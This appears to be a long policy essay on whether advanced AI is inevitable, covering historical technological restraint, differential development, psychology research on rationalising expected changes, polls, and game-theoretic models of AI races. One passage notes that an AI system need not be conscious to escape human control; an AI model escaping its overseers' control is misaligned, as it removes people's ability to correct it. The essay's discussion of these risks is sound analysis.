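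Some inventions also arrived very late. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, cites the flying shuttle, a simple device that sped up weaving but appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. In England, investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

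Barnett and colleagues offer evidence from AI itself, estimating from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. That gap is short, but it measures only the delay after the chips existed. Nvidia had developed such chips largely for video games, and *The inevitability fetish* asks whether advances in graphics cards were bound to produce advances in AI. Drago points to further choices, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models and the donations that founded OpenAI. He thinks these brought general AI decades closer. A determinist can answer that other laboratories would soon have done the same. Neither side can test this, so the size of the effect is a guess.

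### What isolated societies had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than ten thousand years. Yet they too had irrigation, street grids, money, a nobility and a standing army. Barnett and his co-authors take this as evidence that societies are not free to develop as they like. They compare it to biology, where octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved very similar eyes.

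Their list of independently developed technologies includes the wheel, an example Drago disputes. The Aztecs made wheeled toys but did not use wheels for transport. The Maya built paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that the Aztecs could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them. On biology, Drago points out that spiders have eight eyes and that species compete successfully in millions of different ways.

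A determinist can allow a longer period, since wheels did eventually reach Mexico. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any missing technology can then be described as delayed. He is right that a claim without a deadline is hard to test, but it could still be true. The problem for Mechanize is that the claim has to allow very long delays. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. Convergence on that timescale supports Bostrom's conjecture, which sets no dates, but it is weak evidence about what people can postpone for a decade or a century.

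### Why competition selects technologies

Determinists have a theory of why societies seldom refuse powerful technology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose work Drago cites, calls his version military-economic adaptationism. Societies whose technologies bring more wealth or military strength tend to conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying. Eventually the surviving societies have similar technology, whatever their members wanted. The theory explains this by competition between societies, without assuming that technology has an inner logic. Dafoe also thinks that accounts stressing technology and accounts stressing social choice can both be correct at different scales.

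Japan illustrates the theory and its limits, because competition eventually led it to adopt modern weapons, but only after more than two centuries. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. Historians dispute how strict the ban was, but Japan's rulers could safely neglect guns as long as no strong rival came near. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

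The strength of the pressure to adopt new technology matters, and it varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how hard they compete. If Milner and Solstad are right, an agreement that made rival states feel safer would weaken this pressure.

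Determinists reasonably answer that rivals may need generations to learn to trust each other, while AI develops in years. Barnett and colleagues add that AI can raise productivity in almost every activity, so a nation that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. This is a strong argument against refusing AI altogether, but a weaker one against limiting the most advanced systems. A country could use existing AI in every hospital and factory while agreeing with its rivals not to train anything more dangerous. It would give up some growth, and how much would depend on how far the next systems surpassed existing ones.

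### The record of restraint

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held back some technologies. They discount the example of nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources can replace it. They think the proper test is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any alternative and which many countries built. They add that Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed because people smuggled out the designs, and that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

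Drago objects that they have narrowed their claim. They first said that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, and now say this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that somebody built the technology, no case of restraint could count against the claim. A fair test needs evidence of the advantage from before the outcome was known, such as what people expected at the time. Maas finds that restraint often did better than people at the time expected, and that many of them thought technologies were inevitable that nobody then built.

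| Technology | What happened | What it shows about forgoing a uniquely useful technology |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Most countries condemned or banned it after Dolly the sheep | Little, because few people want it and any advantage would take decades |
| Nuclear power | The United States nearly stopped building reactors, and other countries continued | Little, because other fuels do the same job |
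| Supersonic airliners | Concorde retired in 2003, and no successor has entered service | Little, because slower aircraft do the job more cheaply |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it | Some, because governments had taken their military potential seriously |
| National nuclear weapons programmes | States abandoned most of them | A good deal about single states, less about the world |

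Barnett and his co-authors call cloning a genuine counterexample, but they think it tells us little because it has been feasible for only about a generation. That is a fair point about permanent renunciation. However, they concede a lot about AI in making it, because a generation without superintelligence is more than most advocates of a slowdown ask for.

Supersonic flight belongs in the same group. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban removed many of the routes on which such an aircraft might have made money. Concorde flew for 27 years but failed commercially, mainly because of its cost. An American company, Boom, flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, so supersonic flight, too, may only have been delayed.

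Biological weapons are harder for the determinists to explain. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Soviet Union signed the later treaty banning these weapons, then secretly ran a much larger programme. The third premise implies that the United States should have lost ground as a result, but it kept its position. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which made biological weapons easier to give up. Sandberg notes that the treaty still has no means of enforcement. He credits a strong taboo with holding the weapons back, "at least for now", and thinks the risk may be growing.

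Mechanize chose nuclear weapons as its example. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned the majority. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If each programme belonged to a different state, about three-quarters of them ended without a lasting arsenal, although the weapons were as uniquely powerful as any technology has been. Some of those states could rely on an ally's bombs, and others gave way to pressure. Still, the record contradicts the idea that every state must adopt an overwhelmingly powerful weapon or be ruined. It is compatible with the idea that somebody will build one, since that takes only one successful programme.

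Even the states that kept their nuclear weapons chose not to build some kinds. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive "death dust". Restraint was easier in these cases because ordinary nuclear weapons already did more damage than any plan required.

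### Technologies nobody sees

Maas argues that histories of technology undercount restraint. Dangerous weapons and the treaties that failed to stop them become famous, while weapons that officials considered and dropped get little mention, and their records may be lost. When historians do find such a case, they may conclude that its backers dropped the idea because it would never have worked. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more study.

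The correction could go too far, because some entries may be bad products rather than cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to a taste for petrol cars, which buyers thought more masculine. But the batteries of the time were also poor, and electric cars returned once batteries improved. Secrecy can also inflate the count, because a hidden programme looks like restraint until someone exposes it. For years, the Soviet Union would have counted as a case of restraint on biological weapons while it was secretly developing them. So the true frequency of restraint is unknown, though it is probably higher than a list of famous inventions suggests.

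In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas also suggests that early investment in a different approach to AI may have delayed neural networks by decades. Neither episode stopped AI permanently, and neither was meant as a safety measure, but they show that funding decisions can greatly change when AI arrives.

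Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply in small, hidden places. Advanced AI has features of both kinds of technology. Training the most capable systems takes huge computing centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want these systems. A finished model is a file, so once it leaks or its owner publishes it, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it, much like the encryption software that spread around the world in the 1990s.

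Maas is cautious for similar reasons. States often gave up technologies that had a long, uncertain path to any payoff and nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies earn money at every step. Public aversion has helped in other cases, but in 2022 Maas thought it weak or absent for AI. That has changed somewhat. *The inevitability fetish* describes AI companies softening their message because most Americans dislike it. Maas concludes that the history offers no reliable blueprint but does justify less pessimism.

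This evidence doesn't prove that people cannot forgo a uniquely useful technology. We know of no clear case in which the whole world permanently gave up a quick and overwhelming advantage, but few technologies offer one, so there have been very few tests. There is much stronger evidence that people can delay a technology, including many cases in which the delay lasted decades.

### One kind of machine?

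The fourth premise is about what form advanced AI will take as well as whether it will arrive. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. They expect the same reasoning to apply to virtually every job.

The example works for cleaning, where most customers care only about the result. It works less well where people want, or the law requires, somebody to answer for a decision, as with a judge or a surgeon. *Levels of AGI* stressed that people can limit the autonomy of a very capable system. Mechanize would reply that hospitals which lift such limits will be cheaper and will outcompete the others. That may be right over a long period, but the outcome then depends on whether patients, insurers and legislators allow such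 competition.

Drago argues for building AI that helps people complete tasks and keeps them competitive. He expects it to become cheaper as companies sell more of it, as solar panels did. In 2025 he also argued that AI agents were still clumsy, but that argument is much weaker now that agents have become far more capable. He also recommends very powerful AI for narrow tasks, like AlphaFold, and personal systems that only their user controls. He acknowledges that neither he nor Mechanize can guarantee success. He thinks the chance to build such tools may be brief, because people who have lost their jobs will have less money to spend on tools that help them work.

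The claim that the consequences are fixed is weaker still, and Barnett does not hold it. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute a great deal of income and will share the gains from automation. If so, the result for ordinary people depends on taxes and on who holds political power. Drago compares an automated economy to a state that lives on oil. Qatar, which Mechanize cites, has treated its citizens well, but the rulers of many other oil states have kept the money.

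Someone can be a technological determinist and still think that a technology's consequences are not fixed. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", accepts that farming methods shape whole societies. For example, rice needs irrigation that many households must manage together, while a single family can grow wheat. But the essay argues that how an inevitable change happens still matters. It says Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. It says the builders of AI should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

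### Changing the order

If people can affect when technologies arrive more easily than whether they arrive, they can try to change which ones come first. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is an early source for this idea, now called differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) point to the growth of low-emission energy to limit climate change as a model. Sandberg points to a much older one from China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

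Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from it. Substitutes do the same job with less risk. For AI, methods for checking whether a model is deceiving its users would be safety technologies, and software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them would be a defensive technology. Drago's tools for workers are an attempt at a substitute.

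Drago's main example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power were long too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised them, manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply, and they now compete on price. Drago says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but that figure is nearer to their share of the world's generating capacity. They produce about a third of the electricity. The example is a good answer to Mechanize's point about nuclear power, because the good substitute did not exist until people decided to create it. But creating it took decades, during which emissions kept rising, and the effort succeeded because cheap solar panels are physically possible. It is still unknown whether an AI tool can ever match an independent agent at most work.

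The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. But Sandberg, drawing on the sociologist David Collingridge, points out that people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about what it will do. AI may be partly an exception, since Good and Vinge described its dangers decades before anyone could build it.

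### What ten years might be worth

Delay can matter even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that building it now would carry a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of preparation would reduce that chance to 10 percent.

Waiting also has a price. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years, and good AI might save many of them. *Water Above the Ocean* puts this cost plainly, mentioning children who would die and the lives that self-driving cars could save. Make the most generous assumption, that safe AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. With 8 billion people alive, and leaving out births, the expected deaths are:

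- Build now: 20% of 8 billion = 1.6 billion.
- Wait ten years: 0.6 billion + 10% of the remaining 7.4 billion = 1.34 billion.

Waiting saves about 260 million lives on average, even under an assumption that favours building now. This advantage disappears if preparation reduces the risk too little. The reduction needed for waiting to save lives depends on how many of the decade's deaths safe AI would prevent.

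| Share of the decade's deaths that safe AI would prevent | Waiting saves lives if it cuts the risk from 20% to below |
|---|---|
| All | 13.5% |
| Half | 16.8% |
| A tenth | 19.4% |

The starting risk matters even more. If it is 2 percent and safe AI would prevent all deaths, building now would result in 160 million expected deaths, while waiting would result in 600 million even if preparation removed the danger completely. Someone who believes those numbers has good reason to oppose a delay, and someone who believes the earlier ones has good reason to want it, although both agree that the technology is coming. Counting future generations would favour waiting, since extinction would prevent them from living.

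The calculation leaves out some downsides of waiting that are hard to quantify. Maas notes that safe AI might help people survive other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, and a ten-year delay would leave them facing those dangers without it. A less careful developer might also use the time to catch up, which is the concern behind the race argument. The risk falls only if people do the preparatory work. If they do nothing for ten years and the risk stays at 20 percent, waiting leads to about 2.1 billion expected deaths, compared with 1.6 billion for building at once.

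## Whether inevitability claims lower people's sense of control

Waiting ten years to build superintelligence helps only if people use the time to prepare, and people who think nothing they do will matter have little reason to prepare. Inevitability claims may spread this belief. This can be tested, but psychologists who study how people react to expected changes have mostly looked at changes such as new laws and tuition fees.

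### Agency, fatalism and pessimism

Perceived agency is a person's belief that they, or people acting together, can affect an outcome. Personal agency covers actions such as refusing to use a chatbot or retraining for another job, and collective agency covers actions such as passing a law. A voter who thinks her vote won't change AI policy is almost certainly right, but she may still believe that millions of voters could change it. A low sense of personal agency is therefore realistic when whole countries are building a technology, and collective agency matters more for public decisions.

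The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, measured collective agency in its research for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Respondents rated statements such as "It is realistic to believe that our government can reduce bias in AI", and similar ones about corporations and about "we, as a society". Asking about each separately is useful because someone may trust the government to act and have no faith in companies. However, some of the statements concern what the government can do, and others concern whether respondents are optimistic that it will, so an average of the two mixes belief in people's power to act with optimism that they will use it. A person who thinks Congress could easily pass a law but never will would agree with the first kind and reject the second.

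Fatalism and pessimism differ in a similar way. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, while pessimism is the expectation that it will be bad. A person can hold either without the other, as these invented statements show.

| | Expects a good outcome | Expects a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks people can change it | "AI will cure diseases if we fund the right research." | "AI will be a disaster unless governments stop it." |
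| Thinks nobody can change it | "AI will make everyone rich, whatever politicians do." | "AI will ruin us, and there is nothing to be done." |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is pessimistic but not fatalistic, since it campaigns for an international halt. Fatalists can also be cheerful. A survey that measures only worry therefore cannot distinguish campaigners from people who have given up, and it will miss cheerful fatalists.

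### Accepting what seems likely

Social psychologists have two opposed accounts of how people respond when an unwelcome change is coming. In the first, people come to accept it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), surveying 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read one of five versions of an expert forecast, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, then rated how desirable each man's victory would be on a nine-point scale.

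Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when it looked more likely, and so did Democrats, who already wanted him to win. The test statistics imply a correlation between forecast and rating of about 0.4 for Republicans and 0.2 for Democrats. Democrats also rated a Bush presidency more favorably as his chances rose, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. The ratings of people who supported neither party did not change noticeably.

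Kay and his co-authors call this adjustment rationalisation, meaning that people bring their wishes into line with their expectations. But a forecast of the vote also shows which candidate is popular, so some respondents may have favoured a candidate because others did. To rule this out, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a tuition change over the next three years at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Each student read about either a rise or a cut, which was either very large or very small. The more likely a large rise seemed, the less the students minded it, with a correlation of about 0.5. Small changes produced no such pattern, presumably because people have little reason to rationalise a change that hardly affects them. Students still preferred cuts to rises.

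The psychologist Kristin Laurin later studied real changes as they took effect. The abstract of *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, and Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes their samples.

| Change | People surveyed | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco bans plastic water bottles, 2014 | 29 residents the day before, 50 the following week | More favourable views of the ban |
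| Ontario bans smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, 2015 | 127 smokers two days before, 121 two days after | Smokers surveyed after the ban said they had smoked less in those places than they had previously reported |
| Donald Trump becomes president, 2017 | 621 Americans, at three points in time | People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about him as more negative |

The inauguration study is the strongest of the three. It followed the same people over time, and Laurin registered the analysis in advance, so she could not choose a method after seeing the results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, even people who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration tended to become more favourable. But a two-to-one ratio of people who became more positive to people who became more negative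 doesn't show how common either change was. The ratio would be the same if the figures were 60 and 30 percent or 10 and 5 percent. Laurin also couldn't randomly assign people to live before or after an inauguration, so other events that week may have contributed.

Attitudes shifted when each change took effect, even though people already had reason to expect it. Both bans were already law, and by mid-January few Americans doubted that Trump would become president. If the same holds for AI, a claim that superintelligence is certain to come in ten years may do less to reconcile people to it than the appearance of AI agents in their own offices.

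Laurin also suggests that as a situation comes to feel real, people may feel less able to change it and more able to adjust their own response, in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* Critics of inevitability claims fear exactly this, but Laurin offered it as a guess, introduced with "It may be". Her studies measured how people felt about a change and how real it seemed to them.

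### Resisting what might still be stopped

The second account predicts resistance. Reactance is the tendency to value a freedom more when somebody threatens it. In a classic experiment, people who learned that they could not choose a particular record as a gift rated it as much more desirable. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that people accept a restriction that is sure to happen and resist one that might not.

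They tested this on 76 undergraduates, all of whom read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students then rated how much they supported the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

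The table compares each group that read a version of the law with the group that read about no law. The figures are standardised regression coefficients, where zero means no difference and a positive number means a more favourable attitude.

| | Law certain | Law likely but not certain |
|---|---|---|
| All students | +0.26 | −0.18 |
| Students who drove often | +0.41 | −0.40 |
| Students who rarely drove | No clear effect | No clear effect |

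The −0.18 figure was not quite statistically significant, but both figures for frequent drivers were. As with tuition fees, the people with the most at stake showed the largest change.

Students might have taken the law's certainty as a sign that it was a good law, since nobody seemed to be opposing it. To test this, Laurin and her co-authors ran a second study with 258 American adults and a ban on using a phone while driving. Half the participants read about a ban in the United States and half about the same ban in India. If certainty merely signalled a good law, it should have changed attitudes in both groups, but it changed them only among people who read about an American ban. Compared with people who read of no ban, they cared less about phoning at the wheel when the ban was certain and more when it was only likely.

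These studies come closer than any others here to an experiment on inevitability, because the researchers varied how certain an outcome was and kept the outcome the same. But the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second. Comparing two groups of 25 reliably detects only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) or more. Studies this small also tend to overestimate the effects they find.

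The work on rationalisation draws partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. The theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more if they feel they chose to write it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, repeated this classic test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and did not find the predicted effect. Neither Kay nor Laurin used essays, so this result does not refute their findings, but it is a reason to want large replications of them before relying on the exact numbers.

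The findings about tuition and driving also seem to conflict. Students minded an 80 percent chance of higher fees less than a 20 percent chance, yet drivers who read that a ban was very likely objected more than those who had read of no ban. But Kay and his colleagues compared more likely changes with less likely ones, while Laurin and her colleagues compared a proposed change with none. Perhaps people resist a change when it is first proposed, resist it less as it becomes more likely, and accept it once it is certain. The evidence that resistance weakens gradually is thin, since the drivers responded about equally to a ban that was "somewhat likely" and one that was "very likely".

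If this pattern holds for AI, the effect of an inevitability claim depends on whether people believe it. A worker who is convinced that AI will take over her job may start to see advantages in that, while one who suspects that a union or a law could still prevent it may become more opposed. Company leaders can't make AI's arrival certain by announcing it, as a government can with a law, so many listeners will have doubts. Laurin and her co-authors also thought that some changes would be too sudden or too abhorrent for people to accept even when certain, such as the American government arranging all marriages. Human extinction would surely belong in that group.

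All these studies measured how much people liked a change, which doesn't show how much control they felt they had. Someone may come to like a new speed limit and still believe that voters could repeal it, or hate it and feel helpless.

### What experiments on AI have varied

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to forecasts about AI. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigning them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group was given no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation.

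The dates made little difference. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, reports a modest rise in worry across the three dated groups combined. Of the individual dates, only 2060 raised worry significantly, perhaps because respondents found it more believable than an imminent upheaval. The release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Support for measures such as retraining and a basic income hardly changed. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the study would probably have detected a large effect on policy views.

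Menon and Zhang varied the forecast date but not whether anyone could prevent the outcome. A reader told "2030" may think the change is unavoidable or that there are a few years left to stop it. The experiment shows how hard it is to shift beliefs about AI with one short text, and a single inevitability claim might have just as little effect. But respondents read the forecasts when AI agents could do much less than they can now, so the dates 2026 and 2030 may have seemed more far-fetched than a similar warning would today.

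FrameWorks tested something closer to a sense of control in three rounds of survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults in total. Participants in the test groups read a short message about AI, most often about bias and how to prevent it, while a control group went straight to the questions. Explaining that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results made participants less likely to think that AI can run without humans. That belief probably affects whether people think they can control AI, but the two are not the same.

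The evidence about control itself comes from the FrameWorks Institute's smaller studies, which included six focus groups with 36 people in total in August 2023 and interviews with 100 others, half in December 2022 and half in August 2024. One message defined AI as a program that finds patterns in data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". FrameWorks reports that people who heard it stopped talking about AI as an outside force taking over society and began describing it as a technology that humans can control. Some who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured.

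The result is suggestive, but focus groups have no comparison group. Participants knew that the researchers had just shown them a message and wanted their reactions, and people in a group influence one another. The researchers also judged what counted as a change in people's thinking. The survey experiments avoid these problems, and one of them included a version of the same message, but the institute's account of how people saw AI as controllable is based on the focus groups.

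It is also unclear whether the reassurance was justified, which matters because a stronger sense of control is useful only if it is roughly accurate. A system does not need to be conscious to escape human control. A chess program beats its opponents without feeling anything, and neither Good's argument for an intelligence explosion nor Vinge's doubts about confining machines requires a conscious machine. FrameWorks regards fears of a takeover as a distraction from the harm that biased systems already do, so it counts the drop in fear as a success. Someone who thinks a takeover is possible would say that the message made people overconfident.

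Several other recent experiments come close to the question without varying inevitability.

- In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), participants read about an invented assistant called Corion that either could or could not act on its own. They then rated how threatened they felt and whether they would support bans on advanced AI.
- In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants read short scenarios in which people or AI systems handled taxes, welfare claims or bail. The scenarios varied in their warnings, for example that citizens might be unable to contest a decision. The researchers measured perceived control, and expected the warnings to lower it.
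- In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read briefings that described AI in more or less human terms, and answered questions before and after about humans losing control.

All of these change the description of what AI is, what it does or what could go wrong. A limited search found no randomised study that changed only the description of whether people could prevent advanced AI. The claim that inevitability claims weaken people's sense of control over AI is therefore an inference. It rests partly on experiments about fees and traffic laws and partly on Laurin's guess about why people adjust.

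### What polls can and cannot add

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,397 American adults. Seventy percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Only 30 percent of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21 percent.

In the same poll, the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent over those eleven months. If expecting job losses made people fatalistic, that share might have fallen, since people who think nothing can be done have little reason to ask for more rules. This is weak evidence against fatalism, because a person can tell an interviewer that the government should do more and privately doubt that it would help.

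*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 Swedish survey that asked directly about the later stages. About a quarter of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults responded. Of the respondents, 33.9 percent thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28.4 percent thought it would lead to machines that could do every kind of job as well as people.

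In most stage narratives, AI that matches people comes before AI that far exceeds them, so anyone who expects the later stage should also expect the earlier one. At least about one respondent in twenty seems to have expected only the later stage. Some may have imagined a machine that is far more intelligent than people but can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. Others may not have thought about the order, which would mean that people can take in a narrative's frightening final stage without the stages that lead to it.

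People can expect uncontrollable machines without feeling powerless now. A respondent might expect them because governments are doing nothing, yet be sure that a treaty would prevent them. Similarly, polls about wanting control don't measure whether people feel they have it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of business leaders think full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority for their company. Leaders who have control and want to keep it would agree with that, and so would leaders who feel they have lost it.

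The most useful poll would ask each person both whether advanced AI is coming regardless and whether people can influence it. A correlation between the answers wouldn't show that inevitability claims lower people's sense of control, because a third factor could produce both beliefs, or people who already feel powerless could find inevitability claims comforting.

An invented example shows how large a misleading gap could be. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes 500 who distrust politics and 500 who trust it. Among those who distrust it, 70 percent think advanced AI is inevitable and 80 percent feel powerless over AI. Among those who trust it, both figures are 30 percent. Suppose also that the two beliefs are unrelated within each group.

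| | Distrustful | Trusting | Total | Feel powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI is inevitable | 350 | 150 | 500 | 280 + 45 = 325 (65%) |
| Do not think so | 150 | 350 | 500 | 120 + 105 = 225 (45%) |

The poll would show that people who think AI is inevitable are 20 points more likely to feel powerless. But distrust of politics produces the whole gap, so persuading someone that AI is inevitable would not make them feel less powerful. A pollster could correct for this by asking about trust, but could never be sure of having asked about every such factor.

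Researchers face the same difficulty when they fit a more elaborate model to a single survey. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the singularity and AI in general. People who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI (correlation −0.30). The researchers then fitted a model in which fear and general feelings about the singularity shape people's views of its consequences, and those views shape attitudes to AI. In this model, the total effect of fear on attitudes was positive (0.32). The sign changed because fear and general feelings overlap heavily, and the model estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The researchers chose the direction of the effects based on theory. Because they surveyed everyone only once, their data cannot show whether fear of the singularity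 turns people against AI or dislike of AI makes them fear the singularity.

A randomised experiment could settle the direction. All participants would read about the same AI, with the same abilities, risks and expected date. One group would read that it will come whatever governments do, another that it will come unless governments act, and a control group would read nothing about prevention. The researchers would ask separately about personal agency, what governments and the public can do, and what both probably will do, then repeat the questions a few weeks later. They should also ask whether participants believed the text, since the driving studies suggest that a claim people doubt may provoke resistance.

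Such a study would need a large sample, because short texts usually have small effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 across three groups. That is about twice as many as Menon and Zhang surveyed, and fewer than FrameWorks reached over its three rounds.

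## Whether inevitability claims make slowing down harder

People who feel able to slow AI down may still refuse to because they expect someone else to build it anyway. This is the race argument. The head of an AI company who makes this argument controls her own company, so she does not feel powerless in the way that pollsters try to measure. But she thinks that holding the company back would only change who builds the technology.

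The race argument is an inevitability claim about other people's behaviour, and such claims can come true because people believe them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because a false rumour makes its depositors withdraw their money at once.

### When belief decides the outcome

A two-player game shows when belief in a race can cause one. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each result is for A, then for B.

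| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain, but a developer that restrains alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A can then expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is the better choice for A only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so A must think B more than two-thirds likely to restrain. The same holds for B.

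Suppose two developers each choose whether to restrain or race. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. When each is 75 percent sure that the other will restrain, the expected payoff is 3 for restraint and 2.75 for racing, so both restrain and get 4. Then a famous engineer tells them that nobody ever holds back a technology like this, and their confidence falls to 60 percent. The expected payoff is now 2.4 for restraint and 2.6 for racing, so both race and get 2. The technology and the payoffs haven't changed, but each developer can now see the other racing, so the engineer seems to have been right. Game theorists call this an assurance game because the players only need to be sure of each other to cooperate.

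If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 2 + 3p, where p is the chance that the other developer slows down. That is always at least one point more than the 4p from slowing down, because p cannot exceed 1. Neither the engineer's speech nor reassurance changes the outcome, since both developers would race anyway. Only a change in the payoffs helps. If a treaty's penalties took 2 points from a lone racer, the payoff would return to 3 and trust would matter again.

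Between these cases, restraint requires more confidence as the lone racer's prize grows. The required confidence is 80 percent if the prize is 3.5 and 100 percent if it is 4.

Beliefs can also matter in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A developer that breaks an agreement gains 1 point once, by getting 5 instead of 4. If the other side then races in every later round, the cheater gets 2 instead of 4 in each. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the developer expects less than half a further round on average. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other side would notice it and there are later rounds. An AI system that gave its first owner permanent dominance would end the game after one round.

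### Which game describes AI

The argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the winner would gain dominance over its rivals, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* relied on this assumption, and oiip, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, likewise describes the contest between the United States and China as winner-takes-all. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disagreed in January 2026. He expected Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, and noted that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If he is right, a country that raced alone would gain a smaller and more temporary advantage.

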